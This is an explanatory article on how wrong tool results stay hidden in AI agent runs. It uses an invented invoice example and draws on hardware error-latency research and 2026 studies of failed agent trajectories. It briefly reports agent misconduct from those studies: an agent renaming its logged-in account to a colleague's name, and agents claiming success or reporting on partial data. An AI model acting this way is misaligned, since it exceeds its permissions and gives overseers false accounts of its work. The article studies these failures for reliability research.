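# Delayed effects of faults in AI agent tasks: hidden errors, credit assignment and learning to check

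## Faults, errors and failures, and the delay between them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. Most actions are calls to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. One round of reasoning and acting is a step. The full record of a run's reasoning, actions and observations, in order, is its trajectory. Runs can be long. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 61 steps for a coding agent on software-repair tasks.

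Tools sometimes return wrong values that look normal. The agent may then build on such a value and fail much later, at a step where nothing new has gone wrong. The way agents take in results makes this easy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a test of agents on online-shopping tasks, write the process down compactly. At step $t$ the agent reads the history $h_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$, after which

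$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the new pair joins the end of the history. Nothing in this rule tests whether $o_t$ is true. A wrong observation joins the history just as a right one does, and every later action depends on a history that contains it.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned reward. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the finished task is correct. It comes once per run, after the last step, even if the trouble began much earlier. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, scores runs the same way. According to *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a run passes only if the final state of the machine satisfies the tests, and intermediate actions earn nothing.

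### An invoice with the wrong rate

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to bill a Malaysian client in ringgit for 10,000 US dollars of work. At step 3 the agent asks a currency tool for the exchange rate. The correct rate is 4.70 ringgit to the dollar, but the tool returns 4.98. The agent saves 4.98 in its notes at step 4 and spends the next fourteen steps on other things, such as timesheets and the client's tax details. At step 19 it multiplies 10,000 by 4.98. At step 24 it approves the total in the accounting system, which doesn't allow changes to an approved total. At step 27 it opens the client's purchase order to copy a reference number, and the order shows a price of 47,000 ringgit. The agent copies the reference number and carries on. At step 30 it sends an invoice for 49,800 ringgit, which is 2,800 ringgit too much.

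Although the run is invented, the exchange rate is real. Google Finance showed the dollar at 4.98 ringgit in March 2024 and at 6.24 about five weeks earlier, as Saraswathi reported for the Malaysian news agency Bernama. The central bank's own figure on the morning of the March mistake was 4.7015, according to Business Today's *BNM to warn Google over inaccurate ringgit exchange rate published* (2024). A careful reader might question a rate of 6.24, but 4.98 is about 6% too high, and someone who does not follow the ringgit would have little reason to doubt it.

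### Three words for three things

Engineers who work on unreliable computers have precise terms for what happened here. A committee that began work in 1980 developed the terms, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. They start from the service a system delivers, meaning its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

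In the invoice run, the fault is the tool's wrong answer. The error is the figure 4.98 in the agent's history and notes and, from step 19, the figure 49,800 as well. The failure happens at step 30, when the wrong invoice goes out.

A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant when it does not. Activation is the input that makes a dormant fault active. An error is detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if none does. Propagation occurs when computation turns one error into further errors, as the multiplication at step 19 does. A single fault can produce a long series of errors before any failure occurs, and many errors never lead to a failure.

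A component fails when an error inside it reaches the service it provides to another component, and that failure is an external fault for the component receiving the service. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls this step from failure to fault causation, so the chain runs from fault to error to failure and on to the next fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, treating a failure of the server behind a tool as an external fault for the agent. The 4.98 at step 3 is therefore both a failure of the tool and an external fault for the agent. Google's case had one more link, the third party that supplies its ringgit rate. Google said it had contacted that supplier to get the figure corrected, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google Malaysia says sorry over erroneous USD-ringgit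 exchange rate* (2024).

Where such a chain begins is partly a matter of choice. One can blame the tool, the data supplier, or the person at the supplier who mistyped a number. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell write in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that the concept of a fault exists to stop the search for earlier causes, and that the stopping point depends on who is asking. The search can also lead to a fault inside the agent. By the 2004 definitions, an external fault can cause an error only where the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. An agent's readiness to save a rate it has not confirmed fits that description well. Developers cannot repair every tool their agent will use, but they may be able to train it out of saving unconfirmed rates.

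The vocabulary needs one adjustment for agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that ordinary integrity checks confirm only that a stored item is intact. Whether an item in an agent's notes is right depends on its source and meaning. The 4.98 in the notes is false, but a checksum would not detect the error because the figure is exactly what the agent wrote.

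### Dormant faults and latent errors

People often use "latent fault" for two different situations. Suppose the currency tool has had a bug that affects only the ringgit since its release in January, and nobody asks it for ringgit until step 3. Until then, the bug is a dormant fault. It has produced no wrong figure, and only somebody who tests the tool could find it. From step 3 on, the agent's history contains a wrong figure. This is a latent error, and somebody has to examine the agent's records to find it. In the earlier report, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the two when they describe maintenance checks for "latent errors and dormant faults".

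Other authorities use these terms differently. The entries in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, are not consistent with one another. Its entry for *latent fault* (2024) describes a fault that has not become apparent, whether or not it has had any effect yet. Its entry for *fault* (2015) describes an inability to perform as required because of an internal state, which is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues mean by an error. An older entry for *latent fault* (1999) gives "dormant failure" as a synonym. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) uses "dormant" and "latent" interchangeably for faults, and gives fault latency two meanings, one ending when the error appears and the other when somebody removes the fault.

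The measured delay depends on when the error is considered to begin. When radiation flips a bit in a computer's memory, *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016), a guide to very large computers, counts the flipped bit as a dormant fault until a program reads that part of the memory. By the 2004 definitions, the bit is already an error, since stored information is part of the system's state. The saved exchange rate can be classified in the same two ways. If the error begins when the agent first uses the rate, it lasts 11 steps before the failure. If it begins when the wrong rate enters the history at step 3, it lasts 27. Counting from step 3 suits agents better, because the agent could have caught the figure at any step from then on.

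### The timeline

Six moments in the invoice run deserve names.

| Step | What happens | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The tool returns 4.98 | Injection: the error starts |
| 4 | The agent saves 4.98 in its notes | Storage |
| 19 | The agent multiplies by 4.98 | First use |
| 24 | The agent approves the total | Loss of recoverability |
| 27 | The purchase order shows 47,000 ringgit | First visible sign |
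| 30 | The agent sends the invoice | Failure |

"Injection" is a word from experiments, in which a researcher plants the wrong value on purpose. In everyday use the wrong value just arrives. The intervals between the moments are these:

| Interval | From and to | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Injection to storage | 3 to 4 | 1 |
| Storage to first use | 4 to 19 | 15 |
| First use to failure | 19 to 30 | 11 |
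| Fix window | 3 to 24 | 21 |
| Start of the error to first visible sign | 3 to 27 | 24 |
| Observability lag | 24 to 27 | 3 |
| Error latency, measured to the failure | 3 to 30 | 27 |

Error latency is the time or number of steps from the start of an error to either its detection or the failure it causes, so any measurement of it needs to state which end point it uses. In the invoice run, only the failure can serve as the end point. The purchase order at step 27 contradicts the agent's total, but a contradiction on a page is not an error signal and the agent does not react to it, so the error is visible but still latent. The end point also matters in hardware. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), on a chip design for a particle-physics experiment, notes that a stalled circuit registers as a failure only after a detection delay, and that observers who watch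 only the output overestimate how long the circuit ran before failing.

The fix window and the observability lag come from Zhao and colleagues, who marked three moments in each failed run of several coding agents: the decisive mistake, the point after which the run no longer recovers, and the first observable sign. The medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16. The fix window runs from the mistake to the loss of recoverability, and the observability lag runs from there to the first sign. Zhao and colleagues use "error" to mean a step at which something goes wrong, while Avižienis and colleagues, in the dependability tradition, use it to mean a wrong piece of state. For a wrong tool result, the fix window naturally starts at the step when the result arrives. The first sign can also come before the loss of recoverability, which gives the agent a warning it can still act on.

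Loss of recoverability is the hardest of the six moments to identify. It is easy in the example because the accounting system does not allow changes to an approved total. Most runs have no such barrier, and the agent could go back but never does. Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they saw no recovery afterwards, not that recovery was impossible.

Shen and colleagues replace the judgement with a measurement. They restart the agent many times from a given point in a failed run and count how often it succeeds. The share of successes estimates what they call the prefix value,

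$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid h_t, \pi, \text{budget } B - t\,],$$

which is the probability that the agent $\pi$ completes the task ($Y = 1$) from the history $h_t$ with the $B - t$ steps it has left. Their point of no return is the earliest step from which the upper confidence bound on $V$ stays at or below 0.15. With made-up numbers, the invoice run might have a value of 0.9 before step 3 and 0.5 once 4.98 is in the history, since some of the restarted runs would look the rate up again. The value might then fall to 0.2 after the multiplication and to 0 after the approval. The drops of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to the 0.9 the agent began with, so this method can divide the loss among several steps.

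Recoverability also depends on what counts as a good ending. At step 27 the agent can no longer produce a correct invoice, but it can still stop and ask the consultant what to do. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of safe termination from task completion. After step 30 the agent can no longer end safely either, and restoring its notes to an earlier version would not bring the invoice back. Wang and colleagues describe a published run in a simulated software company, where an agent needed to reach a colleague and renamed its own logged-in account to that colleague's name. It then sent its question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would have left the account with its new name.

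### Two runs with a correct invoice

Suppose that at step 12 the client asks for a bill in dollars. The agent never opens its note about the exchange rate and sends a correct invoice for 10,000 dollars. The error has been masked, meaning that it disappeared before it affected the outcome. Masking also happens when a later value overwrites the wrong one, for example if the agent refreshes the rate at step 15 and gets 4.70. Hardware testers define masking by its result. *CHAOS* (2026), on a tool for planting faults in simulated processors, calls a fault masked if the final result is identical to that of a fault-free run. The invoice agent's error was masked by chance, but "fault masking" also has a narrower technical sense, in which designers build in enough redundancy, such as three components and a vote, for the system to correct errors without having to detect them.

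A run in which luck masked the error gets the same outcome reward as a run in which the agent confirmed the rate. If the agent keeps its notes after the run, it may also use the 4.98 in next month's invoice.

In the other variant the agent makes a check, an action meant to test whether an earlier result is right. At step 19, before multiplying, it looks up the rate in a second source and gets 4.70. The two figures disagree, so the error is no longer latent, 16 steps after it began. The agent looks up the central bank's rate, corrects its note, bills 47,000 ringgit and finishes a few steps later than it would have without the check. The same check at step 25 would also have found the error, but one step after the approval, too late to correct the invoice.

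The detected error still had to be corrected. The older dependability report distinguishes rollback, a return to a saved earlier state, from rollforward, a move to a new state without the detected error. Correcting the note is rollforward. Rollback would have been a poor choice here if it meant returning to step 2 and calling the same tool again. Iannillo and colleagues call a tool failure permanent if it recurs on every call until someone outside fixes it, and a permanent failure would have put 4.98 back into the notes. Under the annotation rules in *ReTerm*, a 2026 study of training for command-line agents, an agent has recovered only if there is an error, a correction and later evidence that the correction worked, and the agent's own claim of success does not count. In the invoice run, that evidence would come at step 27, when the purchase order agrees with the new total.

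Checking a result against a second source is more useful the more independent that source is. Dionysius Lardner wrote in 1834, when "computers" were people, that the surest check on a calculation is to have separate computers do it, preferably by different methods. Google's mistake in March 2024 appeared only in the five-day chart, as Saraswathi noted, so a look at the one-month chart would have exposed it. But if two currency tools buy their data from the same supplier, the agent may get 4.98 from both and become more confident in the wrong rate.

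### When the tool admits that it failed

Suppose the currency tool instead reports at step 3 that the service is unavailable. This is also a failure of the tool and an external fault for the agent. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a signaled failure. It avoids almost all the difficulty of the invoice case because the agent learns of the problem at the step where it occurs. The agent has no number to save at step 4 or multiply by at step 19, so there is no delay for the timeline to measure. The agent may still handle the problem badly, by giving up or inventing a rate, but that would be a new mistake, timed from the step where the agent makes it.

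Many tools make the distinction explicit. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool result carries a flag for success or failure, as Adobe's *Return Value Requirements* explains. A tool can also declare an output format, and its structured results must then conform to it. A rate of 4.98 passes both tests because the call succeeded and the result is a number, as the format requires.

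Silent corruption occurs when a tool call appears to succeed but returns a well-formed, wrong result. Zhang and colleagues call nearly the same thing a "silent error". In their definition, the tool's result at step $j$, $\tilde{o}_j$, differs from the correct result, $o_j^{\star}$, in a way that matters for the task, but it is plausible, fits the declared format and carries no failure signal. One of their categories is the stale value, which was once correct but no longer is. They did not test this category, because an agent can recognise a stale value only with dated evidence, which the agent did not have. Exchange rates go stale daily, so a rate that was correct when the agent saved it can become an error without any fault in the tool.

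The word "silent" has at least three meanings in this literature. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure silent when the system delivers nothing at all. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses the phrase for undisclosed limits of any kind, including a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records while the agent reports on "the records". *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses it for a whole run that fails although its last step looks correct. The invoice run could also fit this last definition, because the agent sent the document correctly at step 30.

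Agents respond differently to the two kinds of tool failure. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. The second figure somewhat overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with large sets of tools, agents never used the text of an error message as an input to a later call, but they treated plausible wrong values as evidence and based further calls on them.

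It is hard to establish how common silent corruption is outside the laboratory. Iannillo and colleagues sorted 14,829 reports of tool failures from public software projects. Of these, 10,393 concerned explicit errors and 1,939 (about 13%) concerned silent corruption, where the output was valid in form but wrong in content. However, the reports include only failures that somebody noticed.

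## How long errors stay hidden in computer hardware

Engineers who studied failing computers in the 1980s had a similar gap in their records, because error logs recorded when the machine detected an error but not when the error began. To learn how long errors stayed hidden, they had to insert faults into real machines or into recordings of those machines' activity.

### Detection takes time

According to Shin and Lee's *Error Detection Process* (1984), most earlier reliability calculations assumed that a computer detects every error at once, or ignored the damage an error does before it is detected. Shin and Lee modelled detection in stages. A fault appears, it causes an error, and after some delay a mechanism detects the error. The fault may also become inactive in the meantime, with or without leaving an error behind.

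How long an error stays hidden depends on the kind of check. Signal-level checks, such as error-detecting codes, examine the raw bits and catch an error immediately or not at all. The share of errors they catch is their coverage, $c$. Function-level checks test whether the system behaves acceptably, for example by setting time limits or verifying results. They catch errors late, after wrong data has had time to spread. The model also includes diagnostic programs that interrupt the work from time to time to look for faults.

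Shin and Lee call a result unreliable if an error is present when the computation ends and the system is still unaware of it. The output may happen to be correct, but nobody has good reason to trust it. For a permanent fault, and without the diagnostic programs, their model implies a simple formula. If an error arises with time $u$ left in the run, the probability that it is still undetected at the end is

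$$(1-c)\,e^{-\beta u},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which function-level checks find errors. Shin and Lee's simulations used $c = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$. With those values, an error that arises four time units before the end has a 5.4% chance of surviving. Raising the coverage to 0.8 halves that to 2.7%, while doubling $\beta$ cuts it to 0.7%. But an error that arises at the last moment has a 40% chance whatever the value of $\beta$, because the slower checks have no time to work.

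Recovery also takes more work when an error is detected late. If a check catches the error immediately, the machine can often retry the operation. Otherwise it has to go back to a saved state, which may also contain the error, or start again. Shin and Lee chose their parameter values for illustration, so the simulations show how the quantities depend on one another, but not how large they are in any real machine.

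### Faults in an aircraft computer

Fault latency is the time from a fault to the first error it causes, and error latency is the time from that error to its detection. Both were hard to measure because nobody could observe when the first error occurred. Earlier experimenters had injected a fault and timed its detection, which gave them only the sum of the two. *Measurement and Application of Fault Latency* (Shin and Lee, 1986) separated them. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, whereas Shin and Lee call it latent.

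They measured fault latency on the Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP), a prototype computer for controlling aircraft, at a NASA laboratory. Its processors work in groups of three on the same task, and a voting circuit notices when one disagrees. The trick was to inject faults that go away. Suppose the experimenter disturbs a pin on a chip for a time $t$ and then restores it. If the fault caused an error in that time, the computer will sooner or later detect it. If the fault was still dormant when it ended, there is nothing to detect. With $n$ injections of length $t$ and $d$ detections,

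$$F(t) = \Pr(\text{fault latency} \le t) \approx \frac{d}{n}.$$

The speed of detection drops out of the calculation, provided that detection happens eventually.

For *Modeling and Measurement of Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessors* (1985), Shin, Woodbury and Lee injected more than 20,000 faults on four circuit boards and kept 15,111 results. On the cache controller, 21% of the faults that held a pin at 0 for 0.01 milliseconds caused an error, rising to 40% for faults lasting one millisecond and 89% for those lasting 20. On the system bus controller, only 43% caused an error even at 100 milliseconds. Estimated mean latencies ranged from about 0.005 to 125 milliseconds, a factor of 25,000 within one computer, which they attribute to how heavily the machine uses each board. They excluded pins where even a fault of three seconds or more went undetected, so the means don't account for faults that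 never surface.

The shape of the distribution was also unexpected. An exponential distribution, the usual choice in reliability models, assumes that a dormant fault is equally likely to become active in any millisecond, however long it has been there. In the FTMP data this rate fell with time. Weibull and Gamma distributions can describe a falling rate. In the Weibull case,

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(\lambda t)^{\alpha}},$$

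and the rate falls whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. The fitted values of $\alpha$ lay between 0.20 and 0.89. For the cache controller both distributions fitted far better than the exponential, but for some faults on the bus controller they were hardly an improvement, and the data could not decide between the two. Some of the falling rate may come from averaging over several pins on each board, since faults on busy pins surface first and those on idle pins remain. Still, a fault that had already been dormant for a while was likely to stay dormant for longer than the exponential model would predict.

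Woodbury and Shin (1990), in *Measurement and Analysis of Workload Effects on Fault Latency in Real-Time Systems*, then varied how much work the FTMP had to do. On the board that holds the system control registers, faults lasting 5 milliseconds caused errors in 10% of trials under light load and 24% under heavy load. Two other boards showed the same pattern. The board that carries the processor's data did not, because it is always fully in use. When the FTMP has nothing to do, its processors run an endless loop of empty instructions.

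### A day in the memory of a VAX

Memory errors can stay hidden much longer, because a corrupted word has no effect until something reads it. Chillarege and Iyer studied this at the University of Illinois on a VAX 11/780, a computer that 20 to 25 people shared at busy times. *Measurement-Based Analysis of Error Latency* (Chillarege and Iyer, 1987) is the journal account, and *Fault and Error Latency Under Real Workload* (Chillarege, 1986), a doctoral thesis, gives the details.

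The study simulated memory errors without damaging the machine. Probes on the connection between processor and memory recorded a short burst of traffic about every 40 seconds while people used the computer normally. Afterwards, a program picked a random address in the operating system's part of memory, marked a bit there as flipped at a chosen time, and searched the recording for the next read. The VAX stores an error-correcting code with each word and checks it on reading, so that read would have revealed the error. The error latency is the time from the flip to that read. Because the recording had gaps, the program treated neighbouring addresses as one group. Chillarege confirmed that sampling more sparsely hardly changed the distribution of latencies.

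| | Error at midnight | Error at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latency | 8 h 3 min | 44 min |
| Median latency | 9 h 19 min | 44 min |
| Share of detected errors found in the first hour | about 10% | 70% |

The errors in both columns were of the same kind, but the use of the machine afterwards differed. Most of the midnight errors came to light from about 8 a.m., when secretaries and other staff began work. There was a lull around 10:30, which Chillarege connects with the hours graduate students keep.

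The figures in the table cover only errors that a read would have revealed. Nearly a quarter of the midnight errors remained undiscovered, so the true average delay is longer than eight hours. In recordings over several days, reads typically found 70% of the errors on the first day, 82% by the end of the second and 91% by the end of the third. The share of errors not found within 24 hours ranged from 9% in one region of memory to 80% in another, so an overall average is of little use.

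Earlier studies had found that computers fail more often when they are busy. This could be because heavy use causes faults, because it uncovers existing errors, or both. In Chillarege's reconstruction, all the errors were in place before the morning's work began, yet the rate of discovery rose sharply with the load, then fell once few errors were left to find. A burst of failures at 9 a.m. may therefore consist of errors from the night before. A log of detections can't separate the faults that heavy use causes from the errors it only uncovers.

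Latency also depends on what is in memory. If a bit is stuck at 0, the fault stays dormant as long as programs store a 0 there. In a second experiment on the same machine, also reported in Chillarege and Iyer (1989), *An experimental study of memory fault latency*, the mean fault latency was 70 minutes for bits stuck at 0 and 15 minutes for bits stuck at 1, because zeros lasted longer in memory. Chillarege suspects that programs clear large blocks to zero and then use only part of them. Once active, faults at 1 took longer to detect, an estimated 45 minutes against 21 for faults at 0, so the total times to detection differed less than the fault latencies.

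Errors surface much sooner in the control store, which holds the processor's internal instructions, than in main memory. Control store errors caused a failure after 310 processor cycles on average, excluding errors that had not surfaced within about 1,000 cycles. The processor reads these instructions constantly, whereas a given word of main memory may go unread for hours.

### Errors that accumulate

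If errors arrive faster than the system finds them, several will be hidden at once. This is a serious problem for recovery procedures, which mostly assume a single fault at a time. Mitra, Iyer and Sloan (1988), in *Measurement-Based Analysis of Multiple Errors and Near-Coincident Fault Discovery*, repeated the memory experiment on an Alliant FX/8, a computer whose processors share memory. They recorded its traffic during working hours over five days and placed simulated errors in the busiest eighth of the memory. Even there, 14% of the errors were still undetected at the end. They estimated that if one new error arrived each day, an error would have a 25% chance of sharing the memory with another hidden one.

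They also estimated that 8% of errors would surface within 50 microseconds of another error, too soon for the machine to recover from the first. That number is probably too high for isolated errors, because the simulation placed about 600 errors at each chosen time, so each error had many more others that could surface close to it than it would in practice. The estimate of hidden errors also comes from comparing these large batches, but a figure of that order is believable because about 30% of errors on the VAX remained undiscovered after the first day.

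### When the experiment ends too early

Every injection experiment has to stop at some point, and some errors will not have shown themselves by then. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, worked out what this does to the results. They define coverage as a function of time,

$$C(t) = \Pr(T_p \le t),$$

where $T_p$ is the time at which the system makes the correct response, such as signalling an error. The estimate is the number of correct responses seen by time $t$ divided by the number of experiments. If an experiment ends with no response, the response may have been about to come, or it may never have come, and the data cannot tell these apart. The estimate of eventual coverage is therefore too low, while the average delay among the responses actually seen is too short.

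Arlat and colleagues applied the method to Delta-4, a European design for fault-tolerant computer networks. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, forcing pins on 86 chips to 0 or 1. Ninety-three percent of the injected faults became errors. In some runs the network kept working correctly even though its self-checking hardware detected nothing. Either an unmonitored mechanism had removed the error, or the error was still there. Arlat and colleagues recommend counting such runs as failures if a cautious estimate is needed.

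The experiments also helped the engineers find mistakes in the recovery software. In an early version, the network tolerated 85% of active faults. In the last version, with better self-checking hardware, it tolerated all but 18 of 4,019. Their calculations qualify Shin and Lee's concern with delay. If the time between faults is much longer than the time needed to handle one, detecting an error at all matters far more than detecting it quickly.

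The placement of checks can distort the measured time to failure as badly as the choice of when to stop observing. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* measures this effect for a particle-physics chip with four processing stages. Across 1,442,840 simulated bit flips, the mean time to failure was 110.4 microseconds according to the existing checks, one inside the second stage and one at the output. Monitors added between the stages gave 44.1 microseconds for the same runs. For faults in the first stage alone, the time fell from 142.0 to 30.3 microseconds, which is 78.7% shorter. For faults in the last stage, the times were the same because all the added monitors sit before it.

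The simulated bit flips were several orders of magnitude more frequent than those radiation causes, so the absolute times mean little. The comparison between the two methods is still sound because both used the same runs. The monitors checked only for stages that had stopped sending data, so they would have missed the case that matters most for agents, a stage that sends a wrong number on time.

### From memory words to an agent's notes

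For agents, too, how long an error stays hidden should depend on when the faulty information is used. In the invoice run, the wrong exchange rate sat in the notes for 15 steps because the agent did not need it, much as a midnight error sat in the VAX until the staff arrived. If the agent had multiplied at step 5, the same fault would probably have caused a failure much earlier. The delay in steps thus depends on the task as well as the error, and an average over many tasks may hide differences as large as those between regions of the VAX's memory.

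Hidden errors should accumulate in agents too. An agent that saves twenty unconfirmed values may hold several false ones, and correcting the exchange rate leaves a wrong tax rate two lines below unchanged. Going back to a saved state helps only if that state is older than the error. Chillarege makes this point about computers, and it applies equally to an agent that returns from step 19 to a copy of its notes from step 10, which already contains the wrong value, 4.98. Delay matters less in Arlat and colleagues' calculations because faults are rare, but agent developers cannot count on that, since a single run may include dozens of tool calls.

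The main difference is what happens when a wrong value is read. The VAX checked each word against its error-checking code, so the first read revealed the error. When the agent reads 4.98 at step 19, nothing checks the value, and the agent multiplies by it to produce a second wrong figure. Heavy use, which exposed errors in the VAX's memory, may only spread them in an agent's notes.

An error-correcting code would not help, because the agent stored exactly what the tool returned. For such errors, the coverage $c$ in Shin and Lee's model is close to zero, and the chance of reaching the end undetected becomes roughly $e^{-\beta u}$. Only function-level checks can still catch them, such as comparing the total with the purchase order or looking up the rate a second time. Computer designers build such checks in and so fix $\beta$ in advance, whereas an agent's $\beta$ depends largely on how often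 it chooses to check.

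## What failed agent runs show about hidden errors

Chillarege and Iyer knew exactly when each simulated error in the VAX's memory began, but people who study agents in ordinary use have to work that out afterwards. A trajectory is better material for this than an error log because it contains everything the agent read, wrote and did, so a patient reader can trace a false figure back to the step where it first appeared. But deciding where the error began is still a judgement, made by someone who already knows how the run ended.

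Three studies from 2026 measure these delays. Zhao and colleagues examine failed runs of coding agents, and Wang and colleagues examine those of multi-agent systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents incidents in a personal assistant that runs day and night. Their figures are hard to compare because the studies start and stop timing at different points.

| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the invoice run |
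|---|---|---|---|
| Fix window (Zhao and colleagues) | Decisive mistake | Loss of recoverability | 21 steps |
| Observability lag (Zhao and colleagues) | Loss of recoverability | First observable sign | 3 steps |
| Distance from origin to symptom (Wang and colleagues) | Earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure | Final output, or the end of the run | 27 steps |
| Silence (Wu) | The system starts to fail while every automatic indicator looks normal | Somebody notices | From step 30 until somebody spots the overcharge |

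The observability lag starts when the run stops being recoverable, so it leaves out earlier steps that the error latency includes. The silence Wu measures covers a later period than the other intervals. The assistant had usually sent something wrong, or failed to send something, long before anyone noticed, so most of Wu's figures measure how long a failure went undetected.

### Mistakes come early

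Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each model worked in three scaffolds, the programs that carry a model's commands to the machine and bring back the output. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run in full and settled the labels. They agreed closely on the timing of the three moments, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement. Starting from the same draft probably helped them agree.

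The decisive mistake is the one that, in hindsight, determined the failure, and it need not be the first. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive mistake came at a median of step 7, and recovery stopped being possible at a median of step 12. The median fix window, the number of steps between those two points within a run, was only one step. It can be shorter than the five-step gap between the medians because it is measured separately for each run. For example, if three runs have decisive mistakes at steps 3, 7 and 11 and stop being recoverable at steps 14, 8 and 12, the medians are 7 and 12, but the windows are 11, 1 and 1 steps long, with a median of 1. The real windows were similarly uneven. In 39.1% of the failed runs there was no window, while 239 runs, about a fifth, remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

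The median for the first visible sign, about step 16, covers only the runs that showed one. Leaving out runs where the error never became visible makes the typical delay look shorter than it is, for the same reason Arlat and colleagues gave for injection experiments that end too soon. Zhao and colleagues put the first sign about ten steps after the mistake, but this is again the difference between two medians, which come from different sets of runs.

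In one run the delay was twice as long. The agent had to build a website inside an existing git repository, a folder in which the program git records every change. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, which the agent took to mean success, but it was still outside the repository. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there without seeing an error message. At step 23 it tried to record the pages with git, which failed because there was no repository in that folder. The observability lag was 17 steps, counted from step 6, but the original error at step 2 was 21 steps earlier.

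Zhao and colleagues describe the move as a silent failure, though the command may not technically have failed. It was written to move the shell to whatever folder the search found, so if the search found nothing, the shell would have stayed where it was and reported no error. Either way, the agent could have discovered the problem at step 3 by checking which folder it was in.

Wang and colleagues also found that most errors began early. They traced 95 failed runs of six systems, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that need research. In those 88 runs, the error began a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and its symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. The mean gap was 17.9 steps, and the longest was 126.

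These distances depend heavily on what counts as the symptom. Wang and colleagues use the step at which the system gives its failing answer as final, or the last step if it gives no answer. An early error is therefore counted as far from its symptom even if somebody could have noticed it right away. In Who&When, the median distance for Magentic-One, where one agent directs several specialists, was 18 steps, and the median run had 33. For CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team for each question, the median distance was 5 steps and the median run had 9. The median distance is a little over half the median run length in both systems, so errors seem to stay hidden longer in Magentic-One mainly because its runs are longer.

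Some runs ended for reasons unrelated to the error. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the model provider's content filter blocked a request, the agents stopped, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. The crash cut short the distance between the error and the end of the run, so nobody can tell how long the error would otherwise have remained.

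Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance for each. Wang and colleagues have no second set of human annotations to check its work against. But Who&When includes human labels for the decisive step of each run, and the starting point Claude marked was within one step of the label in 59% of runs. Where the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because the plan already contained the false assumption that the agent later acted on.

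*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used synthetic tasks with known correct answers, so it didn't need a judge to find errors. In one task, the agent tracks several account balances. In another, it applies a series of edits to a short string, so one wrong edit makes every later result wrong. Across 10,664 runs of nine models, the first error in the longer runs tended to come about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it. The models include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the error rates are a poor guide to current agents.

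Mittal also found that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concluded that agents become more error-prone as they go on. Persistent errors could produce the same decline. Once a balance is wrong, the balances that depend on it will be wrong too, even if the agent does every later sum correctly. The share of wrong steps then rises even though the agent makes new mistakes no more often than before.

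A mistake's position as a fraction of the run also depends on how many steps follow it, since each further step makes the mistake look earlier. Only 18% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' collection ended soon after they became unrecoverable. In another 24%, the agent detected that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 more steps.

Both trajectory studies measure delay only in failed runs, so they leave out an error that an agent finds and corrects after two steps. Such corrections are common. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, and these recoveries took a median of five steps. The study did not mark the three moments in successful runs. If it had, the typical delay might well have been shorter. Including masked errors would have the opposite effect, because an error that never affects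 the outcome can stay hidden until the end of the run.

### Mostly the agents' own mistakes

The invoice run begins with a wrong answer from a tool, but few of the runs in these two studies do. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive mistakes to what they call epistemic causes, meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In another 32.8%, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. Only 9.4% fall into the environment category, which mostly contains obstacles outside the agent's control. Epistemic causes were the largest group for every combination of model and scaffold, with shares between 44% and 80%.

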